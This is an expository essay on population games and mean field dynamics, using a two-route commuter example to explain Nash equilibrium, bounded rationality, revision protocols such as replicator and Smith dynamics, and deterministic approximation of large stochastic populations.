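# Large populations of boundedly rational agents: population games and mean field games

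## What is a population game, and in what sense are its players boundedly rational?

A population game is a mathematical model in which many people, firms or animals each choose among a few options, and the value of an option depends on how many others have chosen it. Economists, biologists, computer scientists and transport planners use such models to study traffic, competing technical standards and animal conflict, among other things. The models belong to noncooperative game theory, the study of agents who choose separately and cannot make binding agreements. They differ from most of that theory because each agent has little effect on the outcome and need not be a good strategist. Agents occasionally observe their situation, choose an option that seems to work well, and sometimes make mistakes. The main question is whether the behavior of such a population comes close to the equilibria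 derived for fully rational players.

### The commuters

In a simple example, drivers in a town can take either of two routes to work. Route A takes 12 + 10x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it, so the trip ranges from 12 minutes when the route is empty to 22 when everyone uses it. Route B is longer but takes 20 minutes regardless of traffic.

Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, also begins with commuters, whose situation is a population game because of three features: there are many agents, each is small, and they are anonymous. Small means that one agent's choice barely changes the payoffs. In a town of 1,000 drivers, someone who moves from B to A adds a hundredth of a minute to the travel time on A, so she can treat the travel times as given. Anonymous means that her travel time depends on how many drivers take each route, not on who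 they are. The agents are also usually divided into a finite number of populations, and everyone in a population has the same strategies and payoffs. The commuters form one population, but a model with both cars and lorries might need two. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) sets out the general version, in which each population has its own size, strategies and payoffs.

With one population and n strategies, the population state x is the list of shares (x₁, …, xₙ) of the population using each strategy. The shares are never negative and add up to one. The payoff function F gives a list of payoffs for each state, where Fᵢ(x) is what strategy i earns in state x. F fully defines the game, and the theory assumes it is continuous. In the commuter example, where x is now just the share on route A, the state is (x, 1 − x). The payoffs are negative travel times, −(12 + 10x)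 for A and −20 for B.

A population state is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use earns the highest available payoff. If everyone drives on A, the trip takes 22 minutes and B would take 20, so this is not an equilibrium. Everyone driving on B is not an equilibrium either, because A would be empty and take only 12 minutes. In equilibrium, both routes must therefore be in use and take equally long. The share x of drivers on A then satisfies 12 + 10x = 20, so x = 0.8. Four in five drivers take A, the rest take B, and every trip takes 20 minutes.

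The same condition has another form, which looks less natural and turns out to be more useful. A state x is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

(y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 for every population state y.

The left-hand side is the change in the population's total payoff if its shares moved from x to y while payoffs stayed at their current values. If every strategy in use already earns the maximum, no such move can raise the total. If some strategy in use earns less than another, moving its users to the better one would raise it. At an even split of the commuters, A takes 17 minutes and B takes 20, and sending everyone to A gives 0.5 × (−17) − 0.5 × (−20) = 1.5, so the even split violates the inequality. This gain depends on holding payoffs fixed, since everyone would need 22 minutes if they all actually moved to A. Some current work, such as *Hierarchical Decision-Making in Population Games* (2025), takes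 the inequality as the definition.

Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium. The general proof uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which establishes that an equilibrium exists without showing how anyone would find it. Sandholm concludes that simply assuming equilibrium play is least convincing in the games where proving existence requires such a theorem.

### Coordination, and rock-paper-scissors

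Later sections use two more games because their populations behave quite differently from commuters. In both games, agents meet in random pairs, and a strategy's payoff is its average payoff against the opponents an agent might meet.

In the coordination game, two agents who both use strategy 1 get 1 each, two who both use strategy 2 get 2 each, and a mismatched pair get nothing. The payoffs to strategies 1 and 2 are therefore x₁ and 2x₂. It is an equilibrium for everyone to use strategy 1, and also for everyone to use strategy 2, which gives each agent twice the payoff. There is also a mixed equilibrium at (2/3, 1/3), where both strategies earn 2/3. This equilibrium is unstable, because if a few agents drift from strategy 2 to strategy 1, strategy 1 becomes the better choice and others have reason to follow. Among the commuters the opposite happens, since extra drivers on A make A less attractive.

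In rock-paper-scissors, the winner of a pair gains 1, the loser loses 1 and a tie is worth 0. Rock earns the share of scissors players minus the share of paper players, and the other two payoffs follow the same pattern. The only equilibrium has a third of the population on each strategy. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, uses a payoff of w for a win and −l for a loss. The equilibrium is the same for any w and l, but their values strongly affect whether a population ever reaches it.

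Random pairing is the most common way to build a population game, largely because it keeps payoffs linear in the shares. It doesn't fit traffic well, because drivers respond to the whole crowd at once, and the delay on a real road hardly changes until the road is nearly full and then climbs steeply.

### Traffic, animals and players without weight

Transport researchers reached this equilibrium largely on their own. *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) traces the problem of two congested routes back to Kohl in 1841 and Pigou in 1920. In 1952 Wardrop stated the general criterion that all the routes in use take the same time and no unused route would be faster for a single vehicle. He also stated a rival criterion, that the average journey time should be as short as possible. In the commuter example, average time is lowest at x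 = 0.4, when A takes 16 minutes and the average driver needs 18.4. But the 60% of commuters on the other road then take 20 minutes, and as they switch to A, the reduction in average time disappears.

In a 1956 book, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten put Wardrop's equal-time criterion into mathematical form. They showed that when the delay on each road rises with the traffic on that road, the equilibrium is the solution of a single minimisation problem. According to Boyce and colleagues, the book got eight favourable reviews, but no reviewer noticed the importance of this result. Charnes and Cooper soon pointed out the connection to Nash equilibrium. Smith (1979) and Dafermos (1980) later introduced the inequality form of equilibrium to handle networks in which traffic on one road delays traffic on another but not equally in return, so there is no single function to minimise.

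Animals of the same species often settle contests without serious injury. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, used game theory and computer simulation to show that this restraint can benefit the individual animal as well as the species. Earlier explanations had usually cited only the benefit to the species. Here a strategy is an inherited behaviour and a payoff is reproductive success, so the animals do not deliberate. Successful strategies become common because the animals that inherit them leave more offspring.

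In the same year, Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, studied games whose players have no individual weight. The players form a continuum, like the points on a line, and under a restriction on the payoffs there is an equilibrium in which each player chooses a single action rather than randomising. In the literature that followed, players can differ from one another much more than in population games. That literature covers less about behaviour out of equilibrium, which is the subject of most work on population games.

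### What equilibrium asks of the players

The assumption that a population will be at a Nash equilibrium needs justification. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, describes noncooperative game theory as resting on two "heroic assumptions". The first is maximisation, which means that each agent understands the situation and chooses the best option. The second is consistency, which means that each agent correctly predicts what the others will do.

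For a driver, maximisation means knowing how long each route would take at each level of traffic, including levels she has never seen. Consistency is harder, because she must foresee that 80% of the town will take route A. Reasoning harder does not obviously help, since both routes take 20 minutes at the equilibrium and no driver has a reason to prefer one over the other. In the coordination game, two agents can each reason faultlessly from different guesses and still choose mismatched actions.

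Game theorists have offered ways to supply the missing knowledge, but most of them work better for a few players than for a large population. Players can talk beforehand and agree on what to do, but Mailath is confident of this only for a small team, and even then some agreements are not worth keeping. A purely introspective argument assumes that everyone already knows everyone else's conjectures, which is nearly as strong as assuming the equilibrium itself. Mailath considers learning the least problematic justification. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) also lists learning as one interpretation of Nash equilibrium, along with prediction by the players and prescription by an outside adviser.

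### Nash's mass action

Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis, which introduced the equilibrium, ends with two interpretations of it, and Nash published neither. One concerns rational players who know the game and play it once, and Nash conceded that it was "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". The other, the "mass-action" interpretation, is based on learning. It stayed almost unknown for decades, as Jörgen Weibull recounted at the Nobel seminar printed as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues.

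Each role in the game has a large population, and each time the game is played, one member of each population is drawn at random to play. The participants need not know the structure of the game or be able to do complicated reasoning. They only learn from experience how well each strategy does. If the frequency with which each population uses each strategy is stable, the participants learn the average payoff of each strategy against those frequencies and use only the strategies that do best. The frequencies are then a Nash equilibrium, because only the best strategies are in use.

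This resolves an old difficulty with mixed strategies. Harsanyi noted at the same seminar that a player in a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many other replies that are just as good, so it is unclear why she would randomise in exactly the required proportions. In a population, no agent has to randomise. A third of them can play rock every time, because the proportions describe how many agents play each strategy.

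Nash assumed that the frequencies were stable and deduced what they must be, but he didn't show that they would settle there. In the coordination game, the frequencies (2/3, 1/3) satisfy his condition, yet any small drift away from them grows. Population size also matters. Suppose 30 agents play this game, 20 using strategy 1 and 10 using strategy 2. Nobody meets herself, so a user of strategy 1 faces 19 others who use it and 10 who use strategy 2. She earns 19/29 on average and would earn 20/29 by switching. A user of strategy 2 earns 18/29 and would also earn 20/29 by switching. No other mixed split of the 30 is an equilibrium either. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) shows that, in games with two players and two strategies, a mixed equilibrium has a finite-population counterpart only if it resists small groups of deviants, which this one doesn't.

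So mass action is better seen as a research programme than as a proof. In Mailath's description of the resulting view, equilibrium is the steady state of a community whose members are "myopically groping toward maximizing behavior". The programme succeeds for some combinations of game and behaviour. Park, Martins and Shamma (2019), in *Payoff Dynamics Model and Evolutionary Dynamics Model*, stress that in those cases a population can organise itself into a Nash equilibrium although its members follow simple rules and know nothing of the game's structure.

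### Four departures from full rationality

"Boundedly rational" covers several limitations in this literature, and a model may include some without the others. None of them implies that the agents are stupid. Mailath asks readers to judge the bounds relative to the complexity of the environment, and the agents in these models look naive partly because the games are simple enough for an outsider to solve.

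Inertia means that agents reconsider their strategies only occasionally. A driver has many things to deal with besides her commute, so on most mornings she takes the usual road without thinking about it.

When a myopic agent reconsiders her choice, she responds to current payoffs without forecasting how they will change. This can be sensible if the other agents have inertia too. When drivers are evenly split between the two routes, A takes 17 minutes and B takes 20. If every driver on B switched at once, A would take 22 minutes and they would all regret it. If only one driver in twenty reconsiders on a given day, the share on A rises to 0.525 and the trip to 17.25 minutes, so those who switched still benefit. A myopic agent overlooks both her own effect on the others' future behaviour and the fact that they are adjusting too. In a large population, the first oversight hardly matters because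 her effect is tiny, but the second can be a serious mistake. In a small group, both oversights would be serious, which is why Mailath thinks this style of modelling is unsuitable there.

Error means that an agent sometimes picks an inferior strategy. The standard version is logit choice, in which she picks each strategy with probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff divided by a noise level η. If A takes 17 minutes and B takes 20, she picks A about 95% of the time when η is 1 and about 57% of the time when η is 10. Errors that lose more payoff are therefore rarer, although in some models all mistakes are equally likely.

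Agents with limited foresight look ahead, but they may plan over too short a horizon or hold wrong expectations about where the population is going. They can therefore behave quite unlike myopic agents. Suppose 70% of the population in the coordination game uses strategy 1. A myopic agent chooses strategy 1, because it earns 0.7 and strategy 2 earns 0.6. An agent who expects the others to move to strategy 2, and who will not get another chance to switch for some time, may choose strategy 2 today. This makes her worse off unless enough agents share her expectation to make it come true. In 1995, Matsui and Matsuyama studied the limiting case, in which agents keep their inertia but forecast perfectly. Mean field games also start from correct forecasts, and each agent plans a whole path for her own changing circumstances. Agents in these games are boundedly rational when their forecasts or planning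 fall short.

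## How do individual revision rules move the whole population?

Nash's mass-action argument assumes that the shares of agents using each strategy have already settled. Whether they do settle depends on how agents change strategies, which a revision protocol describes. The protocol gives the rate ρᵢⱼ at which an agent using strategy i switches to strategy j, and this rate can depend on current payoffs and the population state. A game and a protocol together determine the mean dynamic, a differential equation for the expected change in the shares over time.

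### From alarm clocks to an equation

Suppose every agent carries an alarm clock that rings at random times, on average R times per unit of time. The clocks are independent, and the time until the next ring doesn't depend on the time since the last one. When her clock rings, an agent using strategy i switches to strategy j with probability ρᵢⱼ/R, and otherwise keeps i. R must be large enough that these probabilities never add up to more than one.

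Now follow N agents in state x for a short time dt. On average NR dt clocks ring, and a share xᵢ of them belong to agents using strategy i. The expected number of switches from i to j is therefore

N xᵢ R dt × ρᵢⱼ/R = N xᵢ ρᵢⱼ dt.

The clock rate R cancels. Strategy i gains agents from every other strategy and loses agents to every other strategy. Dividing the net gain by N and by dt gives the mean dynamic:

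ẋᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ ρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ,

where ẋᵢ is the rate of change of xᵢ. The first term is the inflow to strategy i and the second is the outflow. If small changes in the state never cause disproportionately large changes in these flows, the equation has exactly one solution from each starting state.

The equation describes expected motion, while the actual shares move in random jumps of 1/N. In a large population these jumps nearly average out over any fixed period, by a theorem in the next section. *Mean Dynamics*, a textbook chapter on simulating such populations, adds that in models that advance in steps, only a small fraction of agents may revise at each step.

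### Copying other drivers

The best-known mean dynamic comes from a simple form of imitation. When a driver's clock rings, she picks another driver at random and compares travel times. If the other driver had the quicker trip, she copies that driver's route with a probability proportional to the difference. The switch rate is

ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊,

where [a]₊ means a if a is positive and zero otherwise. The factor xⱼ is the chance that the other driver uses strategy j. Putting this rate into the mean dynamic gives

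ẋᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼxᵢ [Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊
= xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ ([Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ − [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊)
= xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ (Fᵢ − Fⱼ)
= xᵢ (Fᵢ − F̄),

where F̄ = Σⱼ xⱼFⱼ is the average payoff in the population. The third line holds because one of the two brackets is always zero, and the fourth because the shares add up to one. This is the replicator equation. Each strategy's percentage growth rate, ẋᵢ/xᵢ, equals the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average.

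For the commuters, the equation becomes ẋ = x(1 − x)(8 − 10x), where x is the share on route A. At an even split, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75. Counting individual switches gives the same rate. The two travel times never differ by more than 8 minutes, so we can set the clock rate R to 8 and have a driver copy a quicker one with probability equal to the difference divided by 8. In a town of 1,000 drivers, about 80 clocks ring in a hundredth of a time unit, 40 of them for drivers on B. Half of those 40 drivers meet someone from A, and three-eighths of those 20 switch to A, which makes 7.5 switches on average. The share on A therefore rises by 0.0075, or 0.75 per unit of time.

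Different behaviour can produce the same equation. An agent might look only at her own payoff and copy a random person more readily the lower it is, or look only at that person's payoff and copy more readily the higher it is. Sandholm shows that linear versions of both rules also lead to the replicator equation, so observing how the shares move may not reveal what the agents are doing. Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation in 1978 to describe animals whose offspring inherit their behaviour, rather than agents who imitate each other.

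In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) gives a reason for copying in proportion to the payoff difference. Agents choose among actions with uncertain payoffs. Each sees one other agent's action and latest payoff, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower an agent's expected payoff, whatever the payoff probabilities for each action. Under every such rule, agents change actions only by imitating someone, and proportional imitation is the best of these rules.

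The more obvious rule of copying anyone who did better fails this test. Suppose one road always takes 20 minutes, while another takes 19 minutes nine times out of ten and 59 minutes otherwise, for an average of 23. The second road is quicker in nine comparisons out of ten, so drivers who copy anyone quicker will gradually move to it. Under proportional imitation, the occasional difference of 39 minutes outweighs the frequent differences of one minute, so drivers gradually move to the first road. Proportional imitation does require known limits on payoffs, because the probability of switching grows with the payoff difference but cannot exceed one.

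### Five standard rules

Besides imitation, four other protocols are standard in the literature. For each, the table gives the switch rate, the mean dynamic, and the rate at which the share of commuters on A changes when they are evenly split.

| Dynamic | Switch rate ρᵢⱼ | Mean dynamic | Change in x at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | xⱼ [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊ | ẋᵢ = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄) | 0.75 |
| Best response | 1 if j is the best strategy, otherwise 0 | ẋᵢ = 1 − xᵢ if i is the best strategy, otherwise −xᵢ | 0.5 |
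| Logit | exp(Fⱼ/η) / Σₖ exp(Fₖ/η) | ẋᵢ = exp(Fᵢ/η) / Σₖ exp(Fₖ/η) − xᵢ | about 0.45 (η = 1) |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | [Fⱼ − F̄]₊ | ẋᵢ = [Fᵢ − F̄]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [Fⱼ − F̄]₊ | 0.75 |
| Smith | [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊ | ẋᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ [Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊ | 1.5 |

When drivers are split evenly, route A takes 17 minutes and route B takes 20. Under best response, every driver whose clock rings chooses A. Half of these drivers were already on A, so A's share grows at a rate of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Under logit choice with a noise level of 1, about 95% of them choose A, so the rate is about 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

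Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, agents compare each strategy with the population average. Route A beats the average by 1.5 minutes and B is slower than average, so A's share grows at a rate of 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. This matches the replicator rate only because the split is even. An agent may leave the best strategy for a worse one, provided the worse one beats the average. Brown and von Neumann introduced the dynamic in 1950, and Nash used a version of it the following year to prove that equilibria exist, but game theorists then neglected it for about 40 years.

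Smith proposed his rule in 1984 for drivers in a road network. An agent picks a strategy at random from the list of all strategies and compares its payoff with her own. The rule differs from proportional imitation only in that she takes the alternative from a list instead of from another driver, so an unpopular strategy is as likely to come up as a popular one. Half the drivers are on B and each switches at a rate of 3, so the flow out of B is 1.5.

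These rates do not show that Smith's drivers adjust fastest, because measuring travel times in seconds would make the replicator, Brown–von Neumann–Nash and Smith rates 60 times as large and leave the best response rate unchanged. A fairer comparison lets each driver revise once per unit of time on average. *Mean Dynamics* does this by dividing payoff differences by the full range of possible payoffs, which turns them into probabilities. The commuters' range is 10 minutes, from 12 to 22, so the Smith rate falls to 0.15 and the replicator rate to 0.075, both well below the best response rate of 0.5. This rescaling changes how fast the population moves along its path but not the path.

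### What the agents have to know

All five rules are myopic, but the amount of information they need about current conditions varies a great deal.

A driver who copies others needs to know two travel times, her own and that of the driver she meets. Smith's rule also uses two payoffs, and Sandholm classes its information requirements as equally weak. But Smith's rule seems to require slightly more, since one of the two payoffs may belong to a strategy that nobody uses. A driver can't ask anyone how long an empty road takes, so she would have to try it or consult a map.

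Best response requires an agent to know which of all the strategies is best, however small its advantage. With 79.9% of drivers on route A, A is faster by 0.6 seconds and every revising driver chooses it, but at 80.1% they all choose B. Simple agents are unlikely to detect such small differences. This jump in choices also means that the mean dynamic can have several solutions from the same starting state. In the coordination game, a population at the mixed equilibrium can stay there, head at once for either pure equilibrium, or wait any length of time before leaving. Logit choice also uses the payoffs of all strategies, but it removes the jump because a small change in payoffs changes the choice probabilities only slightly.

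The Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule also has no jumps, but each agent needs to know the average payoff of the whole population. To calculate it, she would have to know the payoff of every strategy and the share of the population using each one. Sandholm doubts that agents could easily obtain the average unless a planner supplied it.

### Do the shares follow the payoffs?

Two conditions connect these dynamics to the incentives in the game. The first is positive correlation: whenever the shares are moving,

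Σᵢ ẋᵢFᵢ > 0.

The growth rates ẋᵢ add up to zero, so if the sum of each strategy's payoff times its growth rate is positive, growth and payoff are positively correlated across strategies. Geometrically, the direction of motion makes an acute angle with the payoff vector. If the commuters' share on A rises at rate v from an even split, the sum is −17v + 20v = 3v, which is positive exactly when the faster route, A, gains drivers.

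With only two strategies, positive correlation determines the direction of any movement. *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (Falniowski and Pliś, 2025) studies a market in which firms either innovate or keep their existing technology, and each strategy pays more than the other when few firms use it. If both strategies are in use at the start, the market moves towards the same mix whether firms imitate competitors, compare the two strategies' payoffs directly or compare each payoff with the average.

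With three strategies, different rules can move the population in different directions. Suppose the strategies have payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, and a third of the population uses each. Under all the rules without noise, the best strategy's share grows and the worst's shrinks. The middle strategy's share grows at a rate of 1/9 under the replicator dynamic and 1/3 under the Smith dynamic, but shrinks at a rate of 1/3 under best response and 2/9 under Brown–von Neumann–Nash. All four motions satisfy positive correlation, which rules out only half of the possible directions.

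To see why so many rules satisfy the condition, consider what a single switch from i to j contributes to the sum. It adds Fⱼ and takes away Fᵢ, so

Σᵢ ẋᵢFᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ ρᵢⱼ (Fⱼ − Fᵢ).

If agents switch only to strategies that pay more, no term on the right is negative, and any switching makes the sum positive. This is the case for proportional imitation, best response and Smith's rule. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule needs a separate argument because some of its switches lower an agent's payoff, but its sum equals Σⱼ ([Fⱼ − F̄]₊)², which is never negative. Jeng and Martins (2026) point out in *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* that it is enough for the net flow between any two strategies to go towards the better-paid one.

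Logit choice violates positive correlation. With 75% of drivers on route A, it takes 19.5 minutes and is still the faster route. But at a noise level of 1, only 62% of revising drivers choose it, so its share falls. Logit choice does satisfy an adjusted form of the condition, which adds the term −η log xᵢ to each payoff Fᵢ as a bonus for rarely used strategies.

### When resting means equilibrium

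The second condition, Nash stationarity, requires the rest points of the dynamic (the states at which every ẋᵢ is zero) to be exactly the Nash equilibria of the game.

Positive correlation implies half of this, namely that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. At a Nash equilibrium x, (y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 for every population state y. The motion from x points towards some population state y, so Σᵢ ẋᵢFᵢ cannot be positive there. Positive correlation makes this sum positive whenever the shares are moving, so at x they must be at rest. Individual agents can still switch strategies, as long as the flows between strategies balance.

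Imitation does not satisfy the other half, that every rest point is an equilibrium. If all the commuters are on B, a driver whose clock rings can only meet other drivers who use B, so nobody tries A, although it would take 12 minutes instead of 20. For the same reason, a population that plays only rock never starts playing paper. In general, a state is a rest point of an imitative dynamic if it is a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game that contains only the strategies in use.

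The sum Σᵢ ẋᵢFᵢ, which is zero at any rest point, shows how copying differs from choosing from a list. Under Smith's rule its terms are xᵢ([Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊)². They are all zero only if nobody is using a strategy while a better one exists, which is the definition of equilibrium. Under proportional imitation each term has an additional factor xⱼ, so it is also zero when nobody uses the better strategy j, which cannot happen if every strategy is in use. Accordingly, *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (2026) attributes Nash stationarity to the replicator dynamic only in the interior of the set of states, where all shares are positive. *Hierarchical Decision-Making in Population Games* lists best response, Brown–von Neumann–Nash and Smith as having the property everywhere. Logit choice has it only approximately, because its rest points lie near the Nash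 equilibria when noise is low.

A population that starts with every strategy in use never converges to one of the extra rest points, though it can take a long time to move away from one. With 1% of commuters on A, that share grows at a rate of about 0.08 under the replicator dynamic and 7.8 under Smith's dynamic.

The extra rest points arise when agents rely exclusively on imitation, and a small amount of independent search removes them. In Jeng and Martins's example, agents follow proportional imitation plus 0.01 times Smith's rule, so that ρᵢⱼ = (xⱼ + 0.01)[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊. When everyone is on B, the share on A now grows at a rate of 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 instead of zero. Mixtures of this kind satisfy both conditions because the mean dynamic of a mixture is the weighted sum of the mean dynamics of its parts. They are also more plausible than any pure rule, since a real population is unlikely to use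 only one.

Smith's rule and its relatives are the most useful standard rules for Nash's mass-action interpretation. They don't have the extra rest points of imitation, and they don't require the precise knowledge that best response does or the population's average payoff, which Brown–von Neumann–Nash uses. Their rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria, a property called Nash stationarity, but this doesn't guarantee that a population will reach an equilibrium. Whether it does depends on the game as well as the rule.

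### Infinitely many strategies

Everything so far assumes a finite list of strategies, but a driver can leave home at any moment, and a firm can set any price within some range. With a continuum of options, the population state is a probability distribution over them, and the mean dynamic becomes an equation for how that distribution changes. *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* (2023) proves that Nash stationarity still holds for the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic and for dynamics like Smith's. Researchers generally cannot solve this equation directly, so they replace the continuum with a long finite list, such as departure times one minute apart.

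*Choice Paralysis in Evolutionary Games* (Anderson, 2025) shows that this replacement is usually safe over any fixed period. If switch rates have an upper limit and vary smoothly enough with the strategies and the state, the finite versions get arbitrarily close to the infinite one as the list grows. The replicator, Brown–von Neumann–Nash and Smith dynamics meet these conditions in typical games. But the error bound grows exponentially with the length of the period, so it can't be used to determine where the population ends up.

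For the long run, Anderson introduces a condition called choice mobility. If each finite version eventually settles, the family of versions is choice-mobile when the speed of settling doesn't dwindle as the list of strategies gets longer. The infinite population then converges if and only if the resting states of the finite versions do, and to the same limit. Without choice mobility, the result is choice paralysis, where the population takes longer to settle the more strategies agents have. One cause is a switch rate that falls towards zero as the number of strategies increases.

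In Anderson's example, agents who follow the replicator dynamic meet in pairs, losing 1 if they have chosen the same strategy and getting 0 otherwise. With n strategies, strategy i earns −xᵢ, where xᵢ is the share of agents using it, so popular strategies lose users until all the shares are equal. Near that state, the total movement of the shares is at most about 2/n per unit of time, which is 0.2 with 10 strategies and 0.002 with 1,000. If the strategies are instead all the numbers from 0 to 1 and the population has a smooth distribution over them, the chance of meeting someone with exactly the same number is zero. Everyone then earns 0 and the distribution never changes, so it is even only if it started that way, whereas with any finite number of strategies the shares become even over time.

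"Stuck" is a slightly misleading word for this population. Everyone is earning 0, the highest payoff available, so any smooth distribution is already a Nash equilibrium. The finite versions predict the wrong equilibrium. The example also depends on a penalty that applies only when two choices coincide exactly, whereas a driver who leaves at 8:00 also meets traffic from 7:59. Anderson argues that paralysis can persist with a smooth penalty for choices that nearly coincide. For someone running a simulation, the more practical gap is that the theorems cover only the limit of ever longer lists of strategies and don't show how many strategies are enough.

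## When can an average stand in for pairwise interactions?

The mean dynamic describes a population by the share of agents using each strategy. It replaces the random number of agents who switch strategies with the expected number. In games with random pairing, it also replaces the particular opponents an agent meets with an average opponent. The commuter example needs only the first replacement, because the travel time on route A already depends on the total traffic.

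### The average opponent

Let Aᵢⱼ be the payoff to an agent who uses strategy i against an opponent who uses strategy j (this matrix A has nothing to do with route A). A randomly drawn opponent uses strategy j with probability xⱼ, so the expected payoff to strategy i is

Fᵢ(x) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ.

This is the i-th entry of the matrix product Ax. A million agents can form about 500 billion pairs, but their expected payoffs depend only on the n shares. In the coordination game, the rows of A are (1, 0) and (0, 2), which gives the payoffs x₁ and 2x₂ used earlier.

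An agent who meets many opponents will earn close to this average, but an agent who meets only one may earn a very different amount. Whether that matters depends on the revision protocol. *Mean Dynamics* compares the two cases for several rules in the coordination game. When 30% of agents use strategy 2, strategy 1 still has the higher expected payoff, so agents who know the expected payoffs choose strategy 1, and strategy 2 dies out. The result changes if a revising agent instead tries each strategy once, each time against a new random opponent, and keeps whichever did better. She keeps strategy 2 if her opponent in that trial also uses it, which has a probability of 0.3. Both trials earn nothing with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and she then picks at random. In total, 40.5% of revising agents choose strategy 2, and it eventually takes over the population.

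Under proportional imitation, the mean dynamic is the same whether agents respond to payoffs from single encounters or to expected payoffs. The net flow between two strategies is linear in their payoffs, so chance differences between encounters average out. Under most other rules, these differences affect the mean dynamic.

The term "mean field" comes from physics. The atoms in a magnet influence each other's orientation, and in 1907 Pierre Weiss replaced these separate influences with a single field that depends on the average orientation. If an atom can point only up or down, its probability of pointing up in such a field has the same formula as logit choice between two strategies, with temperature as the noise level. For a very large number of atoms, the replacement is exact if each atom influences all the others equally. It fails for a long chain in which atoms influence only their immediate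 neighbours. The mean-field calculation predicts that the chain becomes magnetic at low temperatures, but an exact calculation shows that it doesn't at any temperature above zero.

In both subjects, the average leaves out correlation between particular individuals. The mean-field approximation takes the probability that an agent using i meets an agent using j to be xᵢxⱼ, as if their choices were independent. Suppose 80% of agents use strategy 1 in the coordination game. With random pairing, strategy 1 earns 0.8 and strategy 2 earns 0.4. If the users of each strategy live in separate districts and meet only their neighbours, strategy 1 earns about 1 and strategy 2 about 2, so strategy 2 does better even though the shares are the same.

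### From expected to actual motion

Even with random pairing, the actual shares move in random jumps. Let Xᴺ(t) be the state of a population of N agents at time t, and let x(t) be the solution of the mean dynamic from the same starting state. If small changes in the state never cause disproportionately large changes in the flows, then for any period T and any tolerance ε,

P(|Xᴺ(t) − x(t)| < ε for all t from 0 to T) → 1 as N → ∞.

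The result goes back to Kurtz (1970), *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump Markov processes*, which was about random processes in general, including those in biology, chemistry and epidemic theory. The best response dynamic violates the condition because its flows jump, but Sandholm cites a 2013 extension that covers this dynamic.

The argument uses the law of large numbers. In a town of 100,000 drivers who each revise once per unit of time on average, about 1,000 revise in a hundredth of a unit. Even if they all switched the same way, x would change by only 0.01, so all 1,000 face nearly the same travel times. Their decisions are therefore like repeated draws from one distribution, and the share who switch is close to its expected value. Small errors remain, and they can grow because an error in x also changes how drivers switch later. Over a fixed period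 this growth is bounded, so a large enough N can keep the total error small.

The draws must be independent given the current state. If all drivers listen to the same faulty traffic report, their errors do not cancel out, however many drivers there are.

Kurtz's theorem doesn't specify how large N must be. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, showed that for large enough N, the probability of ever straying by ε or more during the period is at most

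C exp(−cε²N).

Here C depends only on the number of strategies, while c also depends on the game, the protocol and the length of the period. Doubling the population squares the exponential factor, so 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 10,000. Halving the tolerance requires four times as many agents to keep the factor the same.

Benaïm and Weibull left the exact value of c to the reader. In *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability*, Kara and Martins (2023) used only undergraduate probability to derive a weaker bound with every constant written out. The bound is extremely cautious. For commuters who use logit choice with noise level 1, and a tolerance of 0.1 over one unit of time, it applies only to towns of more than 10¹⁶ drivers. It is this cautious because the proof allows for errors that grow as fast as the equations permit, whereas congestion makes the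 commuters' errors shrink.

### How much the commuters fluctuate

For a particular population near a rest point, a direct calculation is much more informative than a general bound. Sandholm (2002) proved in *Evolution and Equilibrium under Inexact Information* that in a large population, deviations from a rest point, multiplied by √N, follow a diffusion, a continuous random motion. The diffusion's average drift is the linear approximation of the mean dynamic near the rest point.

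Suppose again that drivers use logit choice with noise level 1 and revise once per unit of time on average. A revising driver picks route A with probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(8 − 10x))),

and the mean dynamic is ẋ = p(x) − x. It comes to rest at about x = 0.71, below the Nash equilibrium of 0.8 because of the drivers' errors.

Congestion pulls the share back towards this point. The slope of p there is −10 × 0.71 × 0.29, or about −2.06, so a small deviation z changes at a rate of −3.06z. About 95% of the deviation disappears within one unit of time.

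Random switching keeps creating new deviations. At the rest point, about 0.71 × 0.29 × N = 0.206N drivers switch from B to A per unit of time, and equally many switch back. Each of these 0.412N switches moves x by 1/N, so together they add variance at a rate of 0.412N × 1/N² = 0.412/N. The pull removes variance v at a rate of 2 × 3.06v. These rates balance when

v = 0.412 / (6.12N) ≈ 0.067/N,

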